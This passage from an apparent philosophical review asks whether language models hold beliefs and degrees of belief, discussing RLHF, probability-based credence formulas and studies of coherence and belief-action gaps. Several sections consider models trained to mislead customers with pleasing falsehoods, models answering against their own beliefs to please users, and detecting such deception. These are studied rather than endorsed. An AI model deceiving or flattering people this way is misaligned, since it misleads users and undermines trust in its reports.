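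The philosopher Emma Borg makes a related objection, that the norm for a language model's output is plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also talk nonsense and hold irrational views, and we don't conclude from this that people don't aim at truth. That is a fair reply to anyone who points only to a model's errors, but it doesn't address what the training rewarded.

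### Could a model trained to mislead still have beliefs?

The differences between these views are easier to see in a model that learns to please people with falsehoods. In the shop-assistant experiment, Liang and colleagues also used Cramér's V to measure the association between the product information and the model's claims. This measure runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF, although the model had not become equally confused about the products.

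The argument from standards of correctness makes it hard to say that the model believed one thing and told the customer another. If training rewards falsehoods that please people, then falsity is not a defect in the states that produce them, and the training gives the model no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, so a base model trained only in this way could not lie, however skilfully it misled people.

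Levinstein and Herrmann's view handles the case more naturally. Keeping track of the truth can help a model mislead a customer, just as accurate beliefs help a swindler. For example, the model could choose a misleading statement that is literally true, or avoid a falsehood that the customer would notice. Hofweber and colleagues could say that earlier training gave a real AI assistant some beliefs, which later training didn't remove. They would then have to explain which part of the training determines what an internal state is for.

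### Does the model believe, or only its character?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more sceptical. In a 2022 paper that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, he argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at a basic level it only predicts sequences. Similarly, it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan later developed the idea that a chat model plays a character. On this view, we can say that the helpful assistant believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, much as we can say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. It doesn't follow that the system producing the assistant's words has the belief about Canberra.

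The contrast between believing and imagining fits this view well. When a model writes as Charles Darwin and defends the luminiferous aether, the state behind its words is correct if Darwin would have said the same, even though the aether doesn't exist. RLHF could then be rewarding a convincing portrayal of an honest expert, rather than making the model's own states aim at truth.

Some evidence supports the role-play view. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The paper gives this as one reason why it can be harder to attribute beliefs to models than to people or animals.

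However, a model can't accurately play a well-informed, honest character without getting the facts right, so the standard for a good performance comes close to truth. Similarly, an actor playing a doctor would need to know medicine if they had to treat real patients in character. The model also seems to contain something more stable than the character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a persona's answers barely moved the model's internal signal of truth, though other methods moved it more. A role-play theorist can explain why the model defends the aether, but still has to explain what that steadier signal is.

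### What if the states represent nothing?

All of these views except Shanahan's more sceptical remarks allow that something in the model represents the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that training on text alone can produce such representations. In their thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in two castaways' messages. It eventually cuts the cable and replies to both castaways itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut and does not know that the signals are about anything, so its messages seem to have no meaning of their own, even if they look sensible to the castaways. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots" for the same reason.

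If they are right, a reward for truthful answers would make the model produce strings of symbols that people find true, but no state inside it could be true or false, so the argument about RLHF would have no states to apply to. Hofweber and colleagues leave this problem aside. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead use RLHF to answer it, because they think feedback on truthfulness can help give a model's states meaning. They also note that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because of what others have said and written. A model's states could refer to things in the same way.

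A sceptic can reply that the chain works for people because they already have other contact with the world. Experiments on the model's internals are more useful here than further thought experiments. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered "Warsaw" instead of "Poland" because certain layers added a vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the model was about to name China made it answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the result suggests the model used something like a general relation between countries and capitals.

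That relation might still be a pattern in language rather than a fact about geography. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes a test. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney, or Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true capitals or these common pairings more closely, then see which change improves its performance more. A base model would improve by predicting text more accurately, and a model trained to be truthful would improve by giving more true answers. In a similar experiment, pushing two models' activations away from a city's true location made them worse at naming its country. But both models had only learned to predict text, and the researchers didn't test a rival pattern based on language alone.

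The table applies each view to three kinds of model. Most of these philosophers and scientists don't discuss all three, so some entries extend their reasoning to a new case.

| View | Base model | Model trained with RLHF | Model trained to please with falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofweber and colleagues | Generally no beliefs, because its states are for predicting text | May have beliefs if raters reward truthfulness | Gains no beliefs from this training |
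| Levinstein and Herrmann | May have beliefs if tracking truth helps prediction | May have beliefs, whether or not raters reward truth | May have beliefs and say the opposite |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Represents the world, but belief also requires stable dispositions to act | Same, with inconclusive evidence of such dispositions | Same, so misleading claims alone settle nothing |
| Cappelen and Dever | Can acquire the aim of truth from text by truthful authors | Has beliefs, as its answers show | Can have beliefs and still talk nonsense, as people do |
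| Shanahan | Predicts sequences and believes nothing | Plays an assistant that has beliefs | Plays a flatterer or a liar |
| Bender and Koller | Has no states that are about the world | Still has none if it learns only from text and ratings | Produces false sentences but can't lie |

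## Can a degree of belief be read off next-token probabilities?

A degree of belief can't be read reliably off next-token probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues have a formula that turns these probabilities into a number that could serve as a degree of belief. But training can change this number just by changing how a model words its answers, and models often give inconsistent numbers for related questions. The formula also assumes that the model answers sincerely.

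### From tokens to propositions

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. It runs from 0 to 1, and the higher it is, the more contrary evidence it should take to give up the belief. A credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is a very firm belief about Paris, rather than a belief about chances.

A language model assigns each next-token probability to a token, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which usually takes a whole sentence to express. The probability also estimates how a text will continue, not whether a proposition is true, so some of it goes to other phrasings and to common mistakes, as in the first example about Australia's capital.

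Hofweber and colleagues try to bridge this gap with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The idea is to put the whole proposition $p$ into a question, "Is it the case that $p$?", and look at the probability that the next token is "yes". That probability alone would be too low, because a model can also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all assenting replies to get $as(p)$, and those of all dissenting replies, such as "no" and "never", to get $ds(p)$. Some probability still goes to replies that do neither, for instance "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature". The formula leaves these out:

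$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so for practical purposes Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no". They call this the Yes-No approximation, and how close it comes to the full formula may vary from model to model. One could instead tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but adding an instruction changes the text the model is continuing.

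They also exclude replies in which the model comments on its own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that $p$" or "It is doubtful". A model should say it is certain only if its credence is high, and they want to test whether a model meets this standard. If such replies helped to determine the credence, the test would be partly circular.

### What a higher number could mean

Suppose we apply the formula to the same question before and after RLHF, with these invented probabilities:

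| | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Before training, the credence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. After training it is 0.09/0.10, or 0.90, so it has risen even though the model now agrees far less often. The new credence is calculated from only a tenth of the total probability.

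The model may now believe $p$ more strongly. Assent has gone from three times to nine times as probable as dissent, as we would expect if the raters' feedback had somehow made $p$ seem better supported.

The model's habits of speech may have changed rather than its beliefs. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of assent against dissent by the ratio of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ for assenting replies to the average for dissenting ones. If all assenting replies have one reward and all dissenting replies another, tripling the odds requires a reward gap of 1.10 at β = 1 but only 0.11 at β = 0.1. With a gap of 0.11, raters would pick the assenting reply about 53% of the time. At β = 0.1, a very slight dislike of a blunt "no" would therefore be enough to raise the credence from 0.75 to 0.90, whatever the question.

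Or the formula may no longer apply, because the replies it leaves out now contain most of the relevant information. Suppose the other 0.90 of the probability all goes to "Probably not". If we count that reply as 20% confidence in $p$, the weighted average over all replies is 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27, while the formula still gives 0.90. The formula's result is also more sensitive to small shifts in probability after training. Moving 0.02 from the other replies to dissent would lower the credence from 0.90 to 0.75 after training, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 before it.

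Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take the last two possibilities seriously in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. A model can express 80% confidence about Beyoncé's latest album by giving the title *Cowboy Carter* a probability of 80%. It can also give a probability of 100% to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it", and then anyone who looks only at the probability of the title will think the model is certain. RLHF encourages models to put uncertainty into words, or to avoid expressing it, and it may make the token probabilities less calibrated. Hase and colleagues ask whether base models therefore express uncertainty in probabilities and RLHF models in words, and conclude that nobody knows.

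If that is what happens, a formula that uses only the probabilities would measure different things before and after training. Anyone who reports such a credence should at least also report the combined probability of assent and dissent. Asking the opposite question can help too, because a model that training has merely biased toward "yes" will say it more often to both questions.

### Why credences should add up

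Suppose that before training, when the model is asked whether $p$ is false, the probability of assent is 0.35, of dissent 0.45 and of other replies 0.20. The credence in not-$p$ is then 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44. Added to the credence of 0.75 in $p$, that makes 1.19, but the two should sum to 1 because exactly one of $p$ and not-$p$ must be true.

One traditional objection to such credences is that they can be exploited. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in $p$ should be willing to pay 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if $p$ is true. If they also pay 0.44 for a ticket that pays 1 if $p$ is false, they have spent 1.19 and will get back 1 whether or not $p$ is true. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

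Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, which is about accuracy and involves no money. The Brier score counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared distances between these values and the credences:

$$\mathrm{BR}(cr) = \sum_i \bigl(v(p_i) - cr(p_i)\bigr)^2$$

Credences of 0.75 in $p$ and 0.44 in not-$p$ have a Brier score of 0.256 if $p$ is true and 0.876 if it is false, where lower is better. Lowering both credences by 0.095 gives 0.655 and 0.345, which add up to 1 and score 0.238 and 0.858. The new pair is more accurate whether $p$ is true or false, so the model could have become more accurate without learning anything about $p$.

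The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better on accuracy no matter how the world turns out. A believer who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

On this view a base model has no such reason, because it is trained to predict text. For example, the questions "is $p$ true?" and "is $p$ false?" might both usually get the answer "yes" in that text, because each tends to be asked among people who already think so. A good predictor would then give "yes" a probability above 50% in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues therefore apply the accuracy argument only to models trained for truthfulness, so the earlier doubt about whether RLHF is training of that kind applies here too.

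Their definition of credence doesn't require coherence, either. A model whose credences add up to 1.19 still has credences, but it isn't fully rational. That seems right for people, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of whether models' stated probabilities fit their choices, likewise allows that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully fit the rules of probability. But without a coherence requirement the formula is hard to test, because when the numbers are incoherent, we can't tell from the definition whether the problem is in the model's beliefs or in how we measured them.

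### How coherent are the numbers in practice?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a test very close to the Yes-No approximation. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 160 items that each had exactly one of three labels. Of these, 100 were pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and 60 were medical research questions. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

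The two results in each pair should add up to 1. On average the sum was off by 0.29, usually too low, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both questions. It gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" (meaning that the sentence follows) and only 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". Probability going to other tokens can't explain this, because "yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of the total. Excluding the answers where they had less than 80% made almost no difference.

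The researchers then had the model write down its probabilities. The average error fell to 0.12, and the sums tended to be slightly too high. If both methods measured the same credences, their sums would not be off in opposite directions. Much of the incoherence must therefore come from the measurement method, which is a problem for any formula that relies on only one method.

Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, did better, missing by only 0.06 on the same pairs. Its developer says it used reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but the design isn't public, so the training may not be the reason for the better result. The probabilities Jev gave an item's three labels still added up to 1.14 on average. Li, He and Li also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent about statements and their negations.

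Coherence also depends on whether the model has its earlier answers in context. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of future events and checked the answers against three rules. One rule is that a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in 1.

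Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that they share across separate conversations. A credence, or degree of belief, is supposed to exist before anyone asks about it. But a model that has just written "70%" for a claim can give the probability that the claim is false by subtracting from 100, even if it has no settled view of the matter.

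### Coherence without training for truth

These comparisons don't show how RLHF affects coherence, because none tests a model just before and just after it. Contradictions in a real assistant may also come from its pretraining text, so Hase and colleagues trained a small, 83-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial text about an invented world. The text made claims, some of them false, about things such as where someone had studied, and built more complex claims from these using "and", "or" and "not". A Bayesian model fitted to the same text supplied the probabilities an ideally rational reader would assign.

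The language model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts, but its error on the rule that the probabilities of $p$ and not-$p$ add up to 1 was 0.22. For statements joined by "and", the error was 0.34. Apparently the model had learned sentences containing "not" and "and" without learning what those words meant.

The researchers then used a little fine-tuning to change single facts. In one case, they taught the model that Grace Stone Coates had studied at a different university. In this invented world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update her occupation. Among edits that should have changed a related answer, the model gave the correct new answer 1% of the time.

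Hofweber and colleagues are fairly positive about this work because the model's probabilities seemed to vary with how incoherent its training text was. They take this as support for the idea that rational norms have some effect on models. But this model was trained only to predict text, so by their own argument the norms didn't apply to it. It was also very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

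Other work suggests that training on text can produce a good deal of coherence. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models on artificial text and argue that these models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. The text described a very simple invented world, with a few things that differed only in their order. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) studied ordinary models that had only been pretrained, and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayes' rule when they received new evidence. If coherence grows without any reward for truth, finding it in an RLHF model isn't evidence that RLHF gave the model credences.

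Incoherent updates can even accompany better performance. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence, and measured how far the model's new probabilities were from those given by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 in $p$, and assigns a test result a probability of 0.8 if $p$ is true and 0.4 if $p$ is false. By Bayes' rule, its credence after that result should be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or about 0.86. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and the rules of thumb often led to better task results.

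Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. If the 0.8 and 0.4 are bad estimates, an exact calculation will carry the error into the answer. This doesn't contradict Joyce's proof, which guarantees that some coherent credences would be more accurate, but not that those credences follow from the model's other answers.

In one of the tests by Filbry and colleagues, models had to identify an invented protein from experiments, using starting probabilities given in the prompt. Without reasoning before they answered, the models soon gave probabilities far from the Bayesian answer. With reasoning, recent models came very close to it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. But the ability to work out a probability from numbers in a prompt is weak evidence of what the model itself believes.

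Twenty Questions was a better test of that, because the model supplied the probabilities for each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about an unknown animal. But reasoning creates a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. The first token after the question begins a long chain of thought instead of an answer, so the formula would have to add up the probabilities of every chain that ends in agreement.

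### Is there a credence to measure?

Researchers often write as though the answer were obviously yes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine this practice and defend three claims about it:

1. Scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
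3. Even if models have credences, the current ways of measuring them may not detect them.

They support the first claim with scientists' stated aims. Many of these scientists want honest models, and they worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has a confidence of its own to report. If they wanted only useful probabilities, it wouldn't matter whether these matched anything inside the model.

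For the second claim, Keeling and Street consider whether credences are the best explanation of what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes it accurately might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might be using statistical patterns in language. Truth probes show that a model's activations contain information about which statements are true, but that information could belong to some state other than credence. For example, if a model had desires that were stronger for true propositions, a probe could distinguish true statements by detecting the strength of those desires. Even if the state were like belief, it might not come in degrees.

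The third claim is the most relevant here because it covers all the common methods. When a model states its confidence, the number is randomly sampled, so the model might give 95% once and 80% the next time. Asking many times and counting the answers avoids this problem, but the counts depend on the temperature and on any cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off would be a reasonable choice, but they find no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should reflect a credence at all.

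They also consider the Minimal Assent Connection's formula, which they call the "normalised bridge principle", and reject it. The formula counts "yes" and "no" for their meaning, and leaves out words like "triangle" because they express no view about $p$. But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" do express a view. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, both the probabilities and the words express degrees of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

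Hofweber and colleagues leave out the hedged replies so that they can compare them with the credence afterwards. This is sensible for a model that rarely hedges, but much less convincing for an assistant whose training has moved most of its probability to hedged replies, as in the invented example.

The wording of the question is a further problem. A model can give different probabilities after the equivalent questions "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so anyone applying the formula has to choose a wording. *Beyond Calibration* described the same possibility once as "not X" and once as "either Y or Z", and Qwen's results differed by 0.11 on average. One could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that this would need a separate argument for why the average should track a credence.

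I think these objections show that the formula doesn't yet measure credence, but not that it never could. Thermometers were useful before anyone had a good theory of temperature, partly because different kinds gave roughly the same readings. For current language models, different methods of estimating credence often give conflicting results, and for Qwen they conflicted even on the direction of the error.

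Hofweber and colleagues say that their formula captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and that it doesn't work for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. If such a model had a credence of 0.1 in $p$ but answered "yes" nine times out of ten to please the user, the formula would give 0.9. Better wording wouldn't solve this problem. Detecting the lie would require identifying the model's beliefs apart from the text it produces, and Hofweber and colleagues aren't sure that this is possible.

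## Does treating the model as a believer predict what it does?

Treating the strongest instruct models as believers does predict what they do, at least in the simple decision tasks researchers have tried. A single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, predicts most of its answers to other questions about that case. The approach works much less well for weaker models, and even capable ones sometimes act against the confidence they state. None of the main studies compares a model just before and just after RLHF, so they can't show whether RLHF makes a model more like a believer.

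### Belief as a tool for prediction

Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, on the assumption that it is rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an influential version. When we play chess against a computer, we predict its moves better by assuming it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by studying its circuits. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

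Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the idea to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They add that the predictions must be good enough and the beliefs and desires fairly simple. A list of everything a model has written would fit its past behaviour perfectly but wouldn't predict what it writes next.

This approach avoids two earlier difficulties. It needs no formula for turning token probabilities into credences, because any answer or action can count as evidence. It also doesn't depend on what training shaped the model's internal states to do, which was central to the argument about standards of correctness. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls states of this kind "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

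A belief predicts behavior only when combined with a desire. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If a model states a 90% chance of rain and recommends leaving the umbrella at home, we could still say it believes rain is likely by supposing that it wants people to get wet. A serious test therefore has to limit the possible desires in advance. Goldstein and Lederman suppose that a chat assistant wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals given in the prompt. The first three are roughly what developers reward in RLHF.

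### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the idea on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the question was whether a patient from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average result.

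Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these formed four sets of three equivalent problems. In one set, the model had to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%
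- decide on screening, given that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person
- accept or decline a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise

The bet is worth $2p-(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one third, so all three problems have the same threshold. The other sets had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability of a "yes" to decision $j$ depends on $z$ through

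$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

A higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the probability rises. Suppose a decision's threshold is 20%, meaning that the model is equally likely to choose either option at $z = 0.20$. With $\beta_j = 3$, it says yes 83% of the time at $z = 0.30$ and 8% of the time at $z = 0.10$. With $\beta_j = 0.5$, it says yes 57% and 40% of the time, so knowing the belief hardly helps predict the decision. The formula assumes that $z$ equals the model's numerical estimate on average, which sets the scale of $z$.

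The researchers fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose decisions tended to move in the right direction as $z$ rose, but only loosely. The strongest models came close to switching decisions at a fixed threshold of $z$.

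Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference. A formula fitted to two domains and two wordings of the problem also predicted the strongest models' decisions well in the third domain with the third wording.

Asking 15 questions to predict the answer to a sixteenth is impractical. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, all the other answers together gave less improvement, and the single probability gave a smaller share of it.

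Switching between equivalent wordings changed the weaker models' choices more. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the same choice when the prompt stated a threshold. The strongest model showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs. A model may state a probability of 60% and turn down a bet at generous odds, yet both answers may still depend in a regular way on the same hidden number. In that case the model has a degree of belief but converts it inconsistently into numbers and choices.

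These results are good evidence that the strongest models' answers are consistent with one another, but a short formula for kidney-disease risk, combined with a decision rule, would also pass the test almost perfectly. Dennett might say the formula has beliefs in a very minimal sense, though most people wouldn't. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

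Each prompt also repeated the facts of the case and asked for reasoning before the answer. A model could therefore work out the risk again each time and reach similar results because the patient's age and blood pressure were the same. Its answers would then be predictable even if it had no belief that lasted from one question to the next. The weaker models' scores also leave out many cases. Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers to all 16 prompts in only 63% of the Werewolf cases.

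### How to isolate the effect of RLHF

More capable models were more predictable in this experiment. But the models also differed in size, pretraining data, example answers and every kind of later training, and any of these differences could be the reason.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers would need to compare checkpoints from just before and just after that stage. Both would have gone through SFT, so both could follow the 16 prompts. A base model might fail to follow them for reasons unrelated to belief. A third checkpoint, given extra SFT instead of RLHF, would show whether any further training has the same effect. Researchers could also run the RLHF stage twice, once with raters who can check the facts and once with raters who can't, to find out whether rewarding truth matters.

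This design could also distinguish a change in belief from a change in how the model talks. Suppose RLHF led a model to state 40% where it used to state 20%, but its decisions stayed the same. The stated number sets the scale of $z$, so the fitted thresholds would rise from 20% to 40%, but $z$ would predict the decisions as well as before.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) makes the closest existing comparison, testing whether models' answers respected logical entailment. Mistral's instruct models did about as well as their base models, so assistant training may add little coherence of this kind. Further training can reduce coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which models answered the same question several times. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow data often did, including on questions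 about AI safety and about themselves.

### When actions contradict stated confidence

Other experiments make models look much less like believers. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven instruction-tuned models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. If a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 40%, the model should bet on it. No model bet on the side its own estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models usually bet on the other side.

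Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin at unfair odds, so they could do the arithmetic. Learning the market's price doesn't justify their other bets either. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance and sees a price of 40% might reasonably lower the estimate to 50%, but betting on the event would still be the better choice because 50% is above the price.

However, the bets were consistent with one another. Their direction stayed much the same when the researchers changed how the model should value its winnings. An interpretationist could take this as a sign that the models had fairly stable views that their stated probabilities did not capture. Pal and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that a model may have no fixed confidence and instead form a new estimate for each task.

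The mismatch was weaker when the models could look up the answer to a trivia question. The models generally searched more when they were less confident, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Good calibration barely predicted which models would act consistently. Its average correlation with consistency across the experiments was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for accuracy on the task. Both figures are rough because they are based on only seven models.

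These were mostly weaker models than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, which may explain part of the disagreement. The kind of action may matter too. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models stated useful confidence levels but kept answering even when the penalty for errors was so high that abstaining more often would have scored better. Such a model may have an accurate estimate and a strong trained habit of answering. An interpretationist would then have to revise the desires they attribute to the model rather than the beliefs.

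*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier study that Wilder co-wrote, allows for such habits. It tests whether any nearly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities and make the same decisions. The agent may have any preferences about decisions and outcomes, and its objective may include a KL penalty for departing from its usual behaviour, as in RLHF. But once we know its stated probability, we should learn nothing more about the true outcome from its decision.

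Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the diagnoses contain information that the stated 30% leaves out.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found such a discrepancy in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though it was usually small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of what guided the decisions, but fairly little for the stronger models. A model that passed the test could still be lying if it was careful enough to make its decisions fit its false reports.

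Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap between a model's apparent beliefs and its actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fetch a key and open a door in a small maze drawn in text. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then measured how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its apparent beliefs. The loss averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The probe's accuracy on the model's location fell from 35% to 13% after reasoning, so the model's picture of the maze had not become clearer.

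The size of that gap is doubtful, because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. Their predictions were right 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues may have misread the model's preferences in some of the cases they count as acting against a belief. Three examples give more direct evidence of such behavior. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

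Some apparent gaps between what a model decides and what it does come mostly from the way they are measured. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a program searched two models' reasoning for the action they had decided on, and the models appeared to do something else 26% and 22% of the time. When the models had to mark their decision with a tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. This doesn't explain the bets, where the mismatch was with a stated probability, but it is a reason to distrust high rates taken from free text.

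### Views that change during a conversation

A believer can change its mind, so a model that answers differently after a long conversation isn't necessarily incoherent. Its coherence depends on whether its new answers and actions are still consistent with each other.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models' views and actions before and after the models discussed or read something. In the first two rows of the table, two models argued about moral dilemmas and about requests that one would accept and the other refuse. In the last two, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched the topics online, then answered political survey questions. The researchers tested actions with tasks in which each option implied a view, such as choosing cutlery after a question about banning single-use plastics.

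| Activity | GPT-5, stated view changed | GPT-5, action changed | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated view changed | Claude 4 Sonnet, action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Geng and colleagues say that changes in action broadly match changes in stated view, but the match is loose. After debates, Claude changed its action in 40% of cases and its stated view in 25%, so in at least 15% it changed its action but not its stated view. GPT-5's stated views changed early in a conversation, while its actions kept changing later. Some of these changes may be chance differences between sampled answers.

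The reason a model's answers change also matters, because a rational believer should respond to evidence but not to the mere tone of a long text. The researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey topic, found no consistent effect, and concluded that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. Their results for Grok 4 only partly support this. Reading whole conservative texts changed 90% of its answers on ten topics, but so did reading just the 50 most relevant sentences. Either the framing or the relevant content seems to have been enough to change its answers.

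The questions in this study were about morals, politics and which requests to refuse. Views on these topics may be much easier to change than a belief about the capital of Australia.

### Whose beliefs would they be?

If GPT-5 supports a policy in one conversation and opposes it in another, we have to decide whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Candidates for the believer include the weights (the trained parameters that all conversations share), a single conversation, and a persona that can appear in many conversations.

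Chalmers rejects the idea that the weights are the believer, partly because they don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. He also rejects the idea that it is a particular computer, since one machine can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. He favours the conversation thread, even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

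Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer to identify the mind with a single model's part in a single conversation, so that switching models replaces one mind with another. Their reason is that a model stores intermediate results for each token and draws on them later. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line. If a different model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit".

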